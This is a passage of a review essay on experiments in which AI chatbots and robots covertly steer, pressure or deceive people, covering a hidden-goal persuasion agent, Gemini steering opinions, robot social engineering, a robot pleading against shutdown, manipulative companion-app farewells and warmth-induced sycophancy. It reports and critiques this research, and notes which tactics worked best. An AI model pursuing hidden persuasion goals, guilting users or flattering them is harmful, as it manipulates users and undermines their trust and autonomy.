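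The paper's abstract gives different financial rates from its results section. The abstract's rates (62.3% with the manipulative agent and 35.8% with the neutral one) would lower h in finance to about 0.54, which further weakens the claim that people are easier to manipulate about money.

The list of techniques made no detectable difference to the rate of harmful shifts, and Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough. That goes a little too far, because the simpler agent was also given the participant's personality traits and told to reason about their beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities before answering. It's fairer to say that an agent with all of this didn't need the list.

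The strategy-equipped agent adapted its approach to the task. It tried to create pleasant associations in 46% of its replies about emotional problems and 30% of those about purchases. It rarely used guilt in either, but did so about twice as often with emotional problems (5.1% against 2.4%). With purchases, it more often changed the subject when a drawback came up, presented a disadvantage as a benefit, or claimed that time was short.

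People also seem to have been more alert when shopping. In their written comments, 11 of the 38 people who discussed purchases with the strategy-equipped agent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 4 of the 41 who discussed emotional problems with it. This may be because people expect a sales pitch when they shop but not when they ask how to handle criticism. Yet the agent's effect was about as large in finance as in emotional matters, and 79% of the people who shopped with it still found it helpful. The researchers didn't ask directly about hidden motives, so more people may have had suspicions they didn't write down.

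### Politics, investments and supplements

Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on a much larger scale, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Each participant rated their opinion on a subject from 0 to 100, learned more about it and then rated their opinion again. About a third learned from cards with one-sided arguments. The others talked with the model for at least five exchanges while it covertly argued for one side.

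The model received one of two kinds of instructions. Explicit steering instructed it to use specific manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Non-explicit steering gave it a covert goal without mentioning such cues, and instructed it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.

The subject was a public policy (such as replacing India's farm subsidies with a cash payment), how to divide a hypothetical sum between a steady fund and a risky one, or which of two invented health supplements to choose. Participants believed they could then back their final view with real money, by donating part of their bonus to a campaign group, staking an extra bonus on their investment strategy, or giving up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement.

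The table shows the percentage of people who moved toward the position the cards or the model supported, and the percentage who committed money. "Strengthened" covers people who were neutral or already leaned toward that position and moved at least halfway to the end of the scale. "Switched" covers people who started on the other side and crossed the midpoint.

| Outcome | Subject | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
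|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened | Public policy | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Strengthened | Finance | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Strengthened | Health | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Switched | Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Switched | Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Switched | Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Committed money | Public policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Committed money | Finance | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Committed money | Health | 10% | 10% | 11% |

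Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios. In finance, 327 people switched under explicit steering and 175 didn't, while 153 people switched after reading the cards and 282 didn't. The odds ratio is therefore

(327 / 175) / (153 / 282) ≈ 3.44

The corresponding ratio was 2.10 for public policy and 1.42 for health. The researchers conclude that the model was most effective in finance and least effective in health.

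For people who switched sides, this seems right, since the model did best in finance both in absolute terms and compared with the cards. The figures for strengthened beliefs are more misleading. Finance had by far the highest odds ratio under explicit steering (4.76), but the model strengthened the beliefs of a smaller share of people there than in any other subject. The ratio is high because the finance cards strengthened hardly anybody's view. The finance cards gave the views of supposed analysts, the policy cards supposedly summarised search results, and the health cards quoted reviews from people who had supposedly tried the supplements. The ranking by subject therefore partly reflects differences between the cards.

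In health, non-explicit steering by the model strengthened fewer people's preferences than the cards did, a difference just large enough to be statistically significant. Participants in the health task also found the model less knowledgeable (2.8 out of 5 under non-explicit steering, against 4.1 in finance and 4.3 in public policy) and more repetitive. This partly fits the finding that perceived capability increases influence, but people rated the model as most knowledgeable about public policy, where it had less effect than in finance.

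The model had much less effect on what people did with their money than on what they said they believed. The increase in money committed was large enough to rule out chance only in finance. Even there, it's unclear whether the model harmed anyone, because the extra bonus could double, stay the same or halve. If these outcomes were equally likely, a British participant who staked £1 would have ended up with about £1.17 on average. Among acts that cost nothing, the model increased the share of people willing to sign a petition from 34% to about 40%, but it didn't detectably increase requests to speak to a financial or health adviser.

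The three countries also differed on every outcome in every domain. Participants in India were more likely than those in the UK and US to commit money in the policy and health tasks, although their beliefs strengthened less often. But the researchers combined people who had talked with the model and people who had read the cards for this comparison, so the differences may reflect how readily people in each country sign petitions, donate or buy supplements. They don't show that an AI can manipulate people more easily in one country than in another.

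### More manipulative cues, similar results

Akbulut and colleagues also counted how often the model used any of eight manipulative cues in the policy conversations. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of its replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Yet the two kinds of steering changed people's minds about equally often, and the small differences in the policy rows of the table could easily be due to chance.

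Individual cues weren't consistently linked to more or less belief change either. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to where it blamed some other group or cast doubt on their sources of information. These are only correlations, and the model may have turned to fear and guilt when a participant was already resisting. A second language model counted the cues. It was 95% accurate on clear examples, but agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on a deliberately difficult set.

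Manipulative tactics may still help in some tasks. Explicit steering strengthened more people's views than non-explicit steering in finance and health, and made more people switch in health. But nobody counted cues in those conversations, and the instructions also differed in whether they prohibited deception, so the advantage could have come from false claims as easily as from emotional pressure.

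Still, the result for public policy fits Sabour and colleagues' finding that a list of techniques added little. A company that screened its chatbot for guilt trips and false urgency could miss a conversation that steered people just as effectively without them. It would also be harder to say what was wrong with that conversation. If the model gave accurate arguments that people could examine, much of its influence was rational persuasion, and the objection is to the one-sided selection of arguments and the concealed goal. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because it can't separate people who were manipulated from people who were persuaded by a good argument.

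### Why the domains differ

Sabour and colleagues suggest that people trust an AI's apparent objectivity about money but rely on their own intuition about feelings. This version of the matching idea is plausible, but they didn't measure how objective participants thought the agent was in each domain.

Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the effect was strong in finance because a conversation helps people understand technical details that a card can't explain. They suggest that the effect may have been weak in health because the model's built-in safeguards made it stick closely to its instructions, which made it dull to talk to, and because the reviews on the health cards were unusually convincing. Testing these possible explanations would mean, for instance, using the same style of card for every subject or running the health task with a model that had different safeguards.

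Neither study varied perceived agency, so their results can't show whether seeing a mind in the machine made people easier to manipulate, or whether this depends on the task. Sabour and colleagues had every participant talk to the same model but varied its instructions, so the difference in harmful shifts shows what effect a hidden goal can have when the machine is otherwise much the same. Akbulut and colleagues compared a model with a set of cards. The model probably seemed more like an agent than the cards did, but it could also answer questions, respond to objections and supply far more material, and any of these abilities could explain its advantage on its own.

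## What have robots persuaded people to do?

Robots have persuaded people to reveal the names of their pets and partners, let an unknown machine into a locked building, shred documents marked confidential, and bet money they had just won. Most of these experiments date from 2013 to 2021 and used small samples, and some of the most striking had no comparison group. They show that people will do such things for a robot, but few show that people do them because the robot seems to have a mind. Politeness, curiosity or trust in the researchers could explain much of what happened.

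### A treasure hunt that ended in a bet

*Trust and Social Engineering in Human Robot Interaction* (Aroyo, Rea and colleagues, 2018) describes a game based on former hacker Kevin Mitnick's model of "social engineering", or manipulating people into giving up information or acting against their interests. In this model, the attacker researches the target, builds trust, exploits it to get the target to do something, and uses the result.

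The researchers left 61 Italian adults, one at a time, in a playroom with iCub, the child-sized robot that gave advice about bottles and swimming caps in the Paris experiment. Participants knew they would win €7.50 if they found five hidden eggs in 20 minutes. The experimenter introduced the robot but didn't explain its role in the game.

iCub began with a few minutes of small talk, in which it asked for their date of birth, their Facebook username, and the names of their boss, partner and pet. Websites and banks use similar questions to reset passwords, as Aroyo explains in *Bringing Human Robot Interaction towards Trust and Social Engineering*, a thesis that describes the experiment in full. Of the 61 participants, 92% answered every question. The robot couldn't understand speech well enough to hold the conversation alone, so an experimenter timed its scripted lines, which makes this stage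 partly a Wizard-of-Oz study. iCub ran the rest of the game by itself.

The robot probably didn't get more information from people than a human interviewer would have. On seven-point scales, participants rated the questions as not very intrusive (2.4) and said they would have given a person the same answers (6.6). They had also signed a form promising confidentiality, so they had good reason to think the information was safe. However, five people said they were more open with iCub because a machine can't have ulterior motives or prejudge them. These five seem to have been more open because they saw the robot as having less agency than a person.

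During the hunt, iCub pointed towards the eggs and gave spoken clues, all of them correct. Aroyo measured trust partly by whether people searched somewhere else or went straight back for another hint when they couldn't find an egg where the robot had pointed. Among the 37 people who eventually found all five eggs, between half and three-quarters of those in this position went back to the robot while looking for the first egg. By the fourth egg, everyone in that position did. Going back was sensible, since the hints were reliable and the eggs got harder to find.

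iCub then told the 37 successful participants about a sixth egg. They could keep their €7.50, or they could search for it with three extra minutes, doubling their money if they found it and losing everything if they didn't. The robot added that it thought they should try. All 37 accepted, on average about a second before it had finished speaking (its words also appeared on a screen). Only 16 found the egg, so on average the bet was worth

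(16 / 37) × €15 ≈ €6.49

or about €1 less than the money they already had. The loss was only apparent, because the researchers gave everyone €15 afterwards.

62% of the gamblers said that iCub had influenced their decision, and 24% said it hadn't. But no participant got the same offer from a person or from a message on the screen, so the experiment can't show whether the robot made any difference. Some participants said they were excited to keep playing, and €7.50 is not much to lose. Others trusted the people behind the robot. One said that iCub "behaves ethically, because someone ethical programmed it".

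The experiment can't show whether perceived agency contributed to the bet either. Participants rated iCub's agency a little higher than its experience, but everyone who had the chance to gamble did, so their ratings can't be compared with those of people who declined. The increase in perceived mind that Aroyo reports after the game was in experience, and only among people who had gambled.

The 21 people who lost the bet liked the robot more than they had before the game, trusted its abilities more, and were more inclined to share good and bad news with it. The winners' opinions changed less. Participants judged iCub to be about 12 years old on average, and Aroyo suggests that the losers felt some sympathy for it, as if a child had shared their disappointment. With groups this small and so many ratings, some of the differences could be due to chance. If the pattern is real, it would help a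 manipulator, because victims who like the machine more after losing money on its advice are unlikely to complain or to refuse next time.

The team later returned to the treasure hunt with 68 participants, giving iCub deliberate hardware failures to see how unreliability affected trust (*Expectations Vs. Reality*, Aroyo, Pasquali and colleagues, 2021). The study did not test whether people would have accepted the same bet from someone or something else.

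### A robot at the dormitory door

Unlike the treasure hunt, *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) tested people who did not know they were in an experiment. In March 2016, the researchers placed a robot at the entrances of two Harvard dormitories and approached people only after they had met it. The robot was a TurtleBot, a low wheeled platform with no face or arms. A hidden operator drove it and typed its lines, the main one being "Would you let me in?"

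Residents had reasons to refuse. Signs at the doors discouraged people from letting others in behind them, and all students had received an email within the past week warning about thieves who got in this way. The researchers compared individuals with groups of two to five. They also compared the plain robot with one that carried a box of cookies and claimed to be making a delivery for "Robot Grub", a fictional company. In another condition, the plain robot asked to be let out of the building.

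| Request | People alone who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Plain robot asks to leave | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| Plain robot asks to enter | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| Delivery robot asks to enter | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

The cookies made a large difference to people who were alone. Many of those who met the plain robot said they couldn't tell what it was for, while nearly everyone who met the delivery robot thought it was delivering cookies. The disguise gave people a reason to open the door but didn't make the robot's mind more impressive. Individuals let the robot in 19% of the time and let it out 40% of the time. Booth and colleagues conclude that the two were equally likely, which is too strong, because a study with so few people could easily have missed a real difference.

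The researchers asked participants whether they thought the robot was acting autonomously. This is close to asking about perceived agency, since it separates people who thought the machine made its own decisions from people who thought somebody was controlling it. Their answers didn't predict whether they opened the door, but did predict whether they spoke to the robot. Of those who believed it was remote-controlled, 61% spoke to it, compared with 33% of those who believed it was autonomous. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect of perceived autonomy on helping, but the delivery story clearly mattered more.

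Politeness and curiosity both seem likely reasons for letting the robot in. Booth and colleagues suggest that people may have felt it was rude to shut it out. Many stopped to film it, and one woman admitted she let it in only to share the video on Snapchat. People often hold doors for human strangers too. Booth and colleagues cite a US government report in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts around 1999. The settings are very different, but the comparison gives no reason to think robots are better than people at getting through doors.

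In 15 of the study's 72 encounters, somebody mentioned that the robot might be carrying a bomb, and in 13 of those they let it through anyway. Some raised the possibility only in the interview afterwards, so people may not have had a bomb in mind when they let the robot through. The paper's description of its methods also suggests that interviewers asked those who had helped about their "concerns or hesitations" but asked those who had refused why they did so, which would have made the helpers more likely to think of what could have gone wrong. Booth and colleagues offer another explanation, that people in a building with guards and staff assume somebody else will deal with the danger.

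### Obeying a robot in charge

A robot can also give orders. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Cormier, Newman and colleagues had an experimenter keep people at a very boring job, changing the ends of hundreds of file names from "jpg" to "png" by hand. The experimenter was either a man in a lab coat or Nao, a toy-sized humanoid robot that the researchers introduced as having advanced artificial intelligence. When people tried to stop, the experimenter had four set prods to keep them going (Young and Cormier, 2014, *Can robots be managers, too?*).

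*Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, in IEEE Spectrum, reports that 46% of participants kept renaming files to the end for a small plastic robot, some after arguing with it, compared with 86% for a man. This comparison is the main result, and it shows that the robot had much less authority than the man. *Aye, robot* (2014), in the university's own magazine, UM Today, nevertheless reported that people will obey robots "as predictably as you would a human".

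Participants who obeyed the robot may also have been partly obeying the researchers. Cormier and colleagues noted that some participants saw a person, not the robot, as the real authority, and that people may assume a robot is malfunctioning when it makes an odd request. A volunteer who hears "please continue" from the robot running a study can reasonably assume that the researchers want them to continue.

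*Please continue, we need more data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) extended the work with a series of experiments at the same laboratory, so it isn't an independent replication. The experiments compared a robot with a human, with a robot that participants knew to be remote-controlled, and with robots of different shapes. About half of the participants continued for a robot after saying they wanted to stop. Neither the robot's body nor its perceived autonomy had a detectable effect, and Geiskkovitch and colleagues think the robot's perceived authority may matter more. Like the dormitory study, this counts against the idea that people comply because they think a machine makes its own decisions. They may instead be deferring to the role it fills, as they would if a person filled it.

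Authority can reduce a robot's influence. In *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, Saunderson and Nejat (2021) had a social robot suggest answers in attention and memory tasks, and found that it persuaded people less as an authority figure than as a peer. A plausible explanation is reactance, the resistance people feel when their freedom to choose is threatened. People are free to ignore a peer's suggestion, but the same suggestion from a robot in charge may feel like an order it has no right to give. Participants may also have doubted that the robot deserved its authority, and so given its opinion less weight.

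This can be consistent with the file-renaming experiments. Those participants had already agreed to do what an experimenter asked, and stopping meant an awkward confrontation, whereas people can keep their own answer to a memory question without offending anyone. A robot's authority may therefore be more useful for keeping people at something they have started than for changing their minds.

### An android with a professor's face

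In another experiment that Aroyo describes, the robot made more serious requests, asking people to break the experimenter's rules. The robot was an android copy of Hiroshi Ishiguro, a famous Japanese robotics professor, and a hidden operator chose what it said. Participants first read about Ishiguro's achievements. They believed their job was to assess how well the android taught.

After short lessons, the android asked participants to borrow cards from a box that belonged to another professor and take a photo in a room full of signs forbidding photos. It then asked them to go behind a curtain they had been told to stay away from, log into a computer and delete recordings of the session. Finally, it asked them to shred a folder marked confidential and keep all this secret from the experimenter. If they hesitated, it asked up to twice more. Participants got a full point for complying at once,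 less for complying after being asked again, and none for refusing.

The 16 participants in the analysis scored 90% of the maximum on requests that the group considered socially appropriate and 75% on those it considered inappropriate. Nine of them kept the android's secret. They generally knew that something was wrong, and their trust in the robot's integrity fell during the session, but they also felt more rapport with it. Their lower opinion of the robot did not stop them from doing what it asked, just as people in the home experiment poured orange juice on a plant for an erratic robot.

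Loyalty to the experimenter explains this result less well, since obeying the android meant disobeying the experimenter. Participants might still have suspected that the requests were part of the study, or assumed that nobody would leave important files next to a shredder. They also learned the true purpose of the experiment before rating how appropriate each request was, so they may have judged their actions more severely than they did at the time.

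Aroyo thinks the real Ishiguro's fame may have played a major role. If so, people were obeying the authority of the man the android resembled, rather than being influenced by the machine's own apparent agency. An impostor could still exploit this. To test whether his fame mattered, the experiment would have needed at least two more conditions, one with a stranger's face on the same android and one with a human professor making the same requests.

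### Encouragement to take risks

*The Robot Made Me Do It* (Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues, 2021) had the comparison groups that the treasure hunt lacked. Students played a game in which they inflated a balloon on a screen. Each pump added to what they could collect, but the balloon could burst at any moment and leave them with nothing for that round. Some students played alone, some beside a silent robot, and others beside a robot that encouraged them to take risks. The robot was Pepper, according to SciTechDaily.

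Students whom the robot encouraged took more risks, but those who sat beside the silent robot did not, so its presence alone was not enough. The experiment didn't test whether the same words would have worked from a loudspeaker or as text on the screen, so the encouragement may not have had to come from a robot. Pepper's encouragement probably made it seem more like an agent, but the encouragement also told students what to do. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute also points out that the participants were mostly women of a similar age and that the game involved only financial risk.

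Taking more risk in this game isn't always a mistake. Suppose that a balloon is equally likely to burst at any pump from 1 to N. Someone who plans to stop after k pumps will on average collect the value of

k × (1 − k / N)

pumps, which is highest when k is half of N. With N = 100, a cautious player who stops at 20 averages 16, one who stops at 50 averages 25, and one who goes on to 80 is back at 16. Encouragement therefore helps cautious players and hurts reckless ones. To show manipulation, an experiment would need to have the robot push people past the best stopping point, ideally while somebody else profited.

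*Customisation's impact on strengthening affective bonds and decision-making with socially assistive robots* reports a later experiment with the same kind of game, in which a robot sometimes suggested inflating the balloon and sometimes suggested collecting the money. Among the 56 people in the analysis, risk-taking changed by about half a standard deviation between a first session without the robot and a second session with it. This partly supports Hanoch and colleagues, but everybody played without the robot first, so practice could have produced some or all of the change. Letting people customise the robot beforehand made no detectable difference to how much risk they took, which suggests that any influence the robot had didn't require a more personal relationship with it.

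### Going along with a group

Several robots can exert a kind of pressure that one cannot, because people often hesitate to be the only one who disagrees. Psychologists study this with a task that Solomon Asch made famous in the 1950s, in which people make easy comparisons of line lengths after hearing everyone else in the room give the same wrong answer. Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) repeated it with robots in *Children conform, adults resist*. Each of 60 adults did the task alone, with three other people or with three Nao robots, as Gizmodo describes. The companions all gave the same wrong answer in two out of every three tests.

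Adults often went along with the people but not with the robots. Vollmer and colleagues then tested children aged seven to nine (43 of them, according to Digital Trends), who did go along with the robots.

The adults' resistance makes sense if people conform for two reasons. They may follow a group because they are unsure of an answer and the group is probably right, or they may plainly see the answer but follow the group anyway to avoid looking foolish. People worry about looking foolish only if the others seem able to form an opinion of them. The adults may not have thought small robots could do that, so this is one of the few cases where low perceived agency plausibly protected people. The children may have seen more of a mind in the robots, but they may also have doubted their own eyes more, or assumed that the adults running the study wouldn't bring robots that gave wrong answers.

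Findings from other groups of robots are mixed. *Virtual agents and risk-taking behavior in adolescence* mentions an earlier experiment by Brandstetter and colleagues that also found no conformity to robots, and others that did, including among adults. The difficulty of the question probably explains some of the disagreement. In a study by Salomons and Scassellati, participants chose which of six pictures best matched a word, saw the answers of three robots, and could then change their own. They moved towards the robots' answer when all three agreed. Matching a picture to a word is much less clear-cut than comparing lines, so participants may have followed the robots because they thought the robots could be right, rather than to fit in. This is consistent with the iCub experiment, where people switched more often on close calls about weight and sound than on matters of preference.

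### When two robots work together

Robots can act as a group without giving the same answer. In *Scammed By Robots* (2025), Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel put 48 people at a table with two robots that looked like desk lamps and could communicate only by moving. Participants bet chocolate coins on which of three cards was the ace. One robot, the dealer, appeared to shuffle the cards and competed against them. The other, the adviser, pressed a button to show participants which card to choose. A hidden experimenter operated both robots.

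The researchers had arranged for the adviser's card to win each of the first nine rounds, so participants weren't foolish to trust it. In the last round, which was double or nothing, the adviser was right again for half of the participants and wrong for the others, who lost everything they had won. The two robots then turned towards each other and made the same cheerful movement. Only one person in each group tested the adviser's recommendation during the game. So a good record can get people to follow false advice even from a machine with no face or voice.

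Of the 24 people whom the adviser misled, 16 said it had deliberately worked with the dealer to deceive them, and only two attributed the wrong answer to a mistake. One said "it was their plan all along". The misled group rated the adviser as less warm and less competent than the other group did, and had more negative attitudes towards robots in general. A pair of moving lamps can evidently give a strong impression of agency, but here people mostly talked about it after the trick had worked, and it turned them against the robots.

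Losing a bet on iCub's advice made people fonder of it, while losing on the lamp's advice made them feel betrayed. iCub had only encouraged people to take a chance, and nobody in the room appeared to gain when they lost. The lamp gave false information and then celebrated with the winner. A manipulator would do better to copy iCub, or at least to keep the second robot from celebrating.

It's unclear how much the second robot added. Both groups played with two robots, so no participant heard the same false answer from a lone adviser. The group that felt cheated had also just lost its coins, while the other group had won, and losing alone could make people judge robots more harshly. The interviews suggest that the dealer did matter, because it gave the adviser an apparent motive. Of the 18 misled participants who talked about whose side the adviser was on, 14 thought it was on the dealer's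 side.

A pair of robots can also influence people without asking them for anything. Heimann Saadon and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Erel and others in which two robots played a ball-tossing game with a participant but threw the ball mostly to each other. Participants felt left out, and afterwards they were more likely to comply with a request from another human. Erel and colleagues attribute this to participants trying to regain a sense of belonging. If that is right, someone could use robots to make a person more compliant and then make a request themselves, and the person would have little reason to connect the two.

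## How do apparent feelings put pressure on people?

A machine that seems to have feelings can get people to do things without convincing them that they are a good idea. When it says it is frightened or lonely, or does them a favour, people follow the same rules they follow with each other, such as not causing needless distress and returning a kindness. Saying no then makes them feel guilty or rude, so some people say yes. In experiments, this has mostly led people to make small concessions, such as leaving a robot switched on or staying in a chat for another minute. But those experiments were short, and some people talk to the same companion chatbot for months.

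### What refusing costs

Suppose that doing what the machine asks costs a person c in time, money or effort. Let p be the probability, in their mind, that the machine can really suffer, h the harm that a refusal would then do, and s the discomfort they would feel at refusing whatever they believed. They give in if

p × h + s > c

Most people put p low, judging by the median answer of 5% in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues. But a small p can be enough when c is close to zero, so it isn't foolish to humour a robot that you think has a 5% chance of being terrified. The discomfort s is the automatic response that Nass described, which doesn't depend on belief.

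An operator can raise p and h by having the machine talk about its feelings, and can keep c low by asking for only one more minute, a request that can be repeated indefinitely.

### A robot afraid of the dark

In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), 85 people, nearly all of them students, each spent about ten minutes with the robot Nao, planning a week and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. A hidden experimenter controlled the robot. A voice over the loudspeakers then told participants that they could switch the robot off if they liked. With about half of them, the robot cried "Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared that it would not get light again.

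Of the 43 people who heard the robot's plea, 13 left it on, compared with 1 of the 42 who didn't hear it. Those who switched it off hesitated for an average of 10.0 seconds after the plea and 4.7 seconds without it. Eight of the 14 who left it on said they felt sorry for it, and six said they didn't want to act against its will. Other reasons were less sentimental, such as a worry about pressing the wrong thing.

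The plea worked on a sizeable minority, but 70% of the people who heard it still switched the robot off. It expressed both a fear and a wish, so perceived experience and perceived agency probably both contributed, and the experiment can't separate their effects. A robot that asked to stay on without mentioning fear would have helped to separate them.

Horstmann and colleagues also varied how the robot behaved beforehand. With some people it joked and talked about its upcoming birthday, and with others it stuck to the task. This made no significant difference to whether people left it on. Among those who heard the plea and switched it off, people who had met the businesslike robot hesitated longer (14.4 seconds versus 6.2), perhaps partly because an emotional outburst from such a machine puzzled them. People liked the sociable robot more, and those who liked it more felt more stress after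 the decision, but they didn't hesitate longer.

An authority figure can easily override this kind of pity. Horstmann and colleagues describe an experiment in which Christoph Bartneck and others repeated one of Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, with a robot in place of the person supposedly receiving electric shocks. The participants were uncomfortable and showed compassion for the robot, yet all of them went up to the maximum voltage when the experimenter told them to, compared with 40% in Milgram's matching version with a human victim.

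### Favours and flattery

A favour can create an obligation even if the machine expresses no feelings. *How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) is the classic test. A computer appeared to search the web for 76 people, and gave half of them very useful results and the other half mediocre ones. They could then help a computer build a colour palette by comparing colours on the screen for as long as they liked. Some did this on the same computer and others on a second, identical one.

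Among people who had received useful results, those who stayed with the same computer made 11.0 comparisons on average and those who moved to the other one made 5.9. Those who stayed also spent longer on the task (104 seconds versus 60). People who had received poor results and stayed with the same computer did worse work than those who moved, which Fogg and Nass call retaliation.

This effect may be smaller than reported. Fogg and Nass's test statistic for the number of comparisons implies that the groups differed by nearly five standard deviations, which is hard to believe in an experiment like this and may come from a misprint. The result also comes from the same line of research as the 1994 politeness study, which failed to replicate in 2022.

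In *Silicon sycophants* (1997), Fogg and Nass tested flattery on 41 people, each of whom received one of three types of feedback from a computer during a cooperative task. They concluded that people respond to flattery from a computer much as they do to flattery from a person. Each group had only about 14 people, so the study is more useful as history than as a measurement of the effect.

Deferring to someone is another kind of favour, and people tend to return it by listening more to those who have listened to them. Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti (2021), in *The role of reciprocity in human-robot social influence*, tested whether the same happens with the robot iCub. Participants briefly saw two dots on a tablet and reproduced the distance between them. They then saw their partner's estimate and chose a final answer anywhere between the two estimates. Some had met iCub and believed it was their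 partner, while others believed their partner was a computer. The same algorithm produced both partners' estimates, which were far more accurate than the participants' own.

At first people gave the robot's estimates a weight of 0.35 and the computer's 0.26. The partner and the participant then took turns making the final decision. In one condition the partner moved far towards the participant's estimate, and in the other it hardly moved. Participants lost confidence in the robot's accuracy when it deferred to them, and they gave its estimates no more weight than when it kept close to its own estimate.

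They didn't give the deferential robot significantly less weight than before either, despite their lower opinion of it. Zonca and colleagues suggest that people didn't want to show the robot, which could supposedly see their decisions, how little they thought of it. This would be a mild form of the same pressure. Participants did give the robot's estimates less weight at the end, when they knew it would make no more decisions, but the drop wasn't significantly larger than with the computer. I wouldn't rely much on the politeness explanation, since finding no change is weak evidence of a hidden motive.

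### When users say goodbye

Companion apps have a commercial reason to make leaving uncomfortable, because most of them earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what the apps do when a user says goodbye. Users said goodbye in 11% to 23% of conversations in three sets of chat records, and in more than half of the longest conversations, even though people don't have to say goodbye to software.

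The researchers then audited six popular apps, testing 200 farewells on each. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said it was leaving. Two of the researchers classified the replies. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were emotionally manipulative: 13.5% for Chai, 26.5% for Character.ai, 31% for Replika, 57% for Talkie and 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none.

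This is good evidence that users of these apps often got such replies in 2025, but weaker evidence of a deliberate policy. On three of the apps, including the two with the highest rates, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a character written as a jealous boyfriend will naturally object when the user leaves. De Freitas and colleagues say they don't know whether the replies came from developers' instructions or emerged in training.

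To test whether the replies work, researchers had 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie and then send a farewell. Jessie answered with a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. People could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

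| Reply to the farewell | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Seconds people stayed | Messages they sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to tell the user | 16% | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 13% | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 20% | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that it's too soon to leave | 34% | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
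| Says it needs the user | 21% | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral goodbye did. De Freitas and colleagues report that engagement increased by up to 14 times, but that figure is large mainly because people who got a neutral goodbye wrote almost nothing more. The most effective tactic kept people about 80 seconds longer.

That tactic, "Before you go, I want to say one more thing", exploited curiosity rather than Jessie's feelings. Of the five replies, the one that most directly claimed a feeling was "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" It kept people for the shortest time, though still 26 seconds longer than the neutral goodbye.

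People's ratings of their own emotions support the same conclusion. Neither guilt nor enjoyment statistically accounted for any of the extra engagement. Curiosity accounted for some of it after the teasing reply. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages after every manipulative reply but not for the extra time, which suggests that people sent short, irritated answers. This looks like reactance. About a third of the people who answered the arm-grabbing reply expressed discomfort or hostility, and one asked, "Are you threatening me?"

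Still, social norms clearly played a part. In 250 conversations where people sent at least one more message, 43% of the people were polite to Jessie, although 75% repeated that they were leaving. After the reply about needing the user, 54% were polite. One person reassured Jessie after repeated pleas, "You have been more than enough". People can follow the etiquette of parting without feeling guilty, and that would belong to s in the inequality above, not to p × h.

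The experiment probably understates how strongly guilt can affect people in a long relationship, since participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes and were taking part for money. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, the teasing reply worked equally well after 5 minutes and after 15, but teasing should depend less on closeness than the other tactics do, and ten extra minutes is too little time to form a friendship.

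An app that pleads with users to stay may keep them a little longer but lose them as customers. People who read the needy or coercive replies said they were much more likely to quit, while the teasing reply made no difference, even though people recognised it as manipulative. They were saying what they would do with an imaginary app, but if their answers are a fair guide, a company that tracks its user numbers will drop the needy and coercive replies and keep the teasing ones.

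### Training a model to sound caring

A chatbot can also seem to have feelings because its developer trained it to sound warm, without intending to make users feel guilty about leaving. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) documented a side effect of this training in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style, then trained five language models on the result. The rewriting instructions, which appear in the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), called for caring language, validation of the user's feelings and the tone of a trusted friend, but required every fact to stay the same.

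The warm models nevertheless made more mistakes about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, and the warm models' rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness. It was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, because the warm models were more likely to agree with it.

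Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether any retraining would have this effect by training three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better. All but the smallest of the warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests might miss the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

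All five models date from 2024, and more elaborate training methods may avoid the trade-off. The study also didn't test whether people believed the wrong answers. But the trade-off is bad for people who turn to a chatbot when they are upset, because the chatbot that sounds most like a friend may then be the least likely to correct them.

This kind of agreement, which researchers call sycophancy, is common in models that weren't designed as companions. For *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected online posts in which people described something they had done and most human readers thought the poster was in the wrong. Language models took the poster's side in 51% of these cases, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*.

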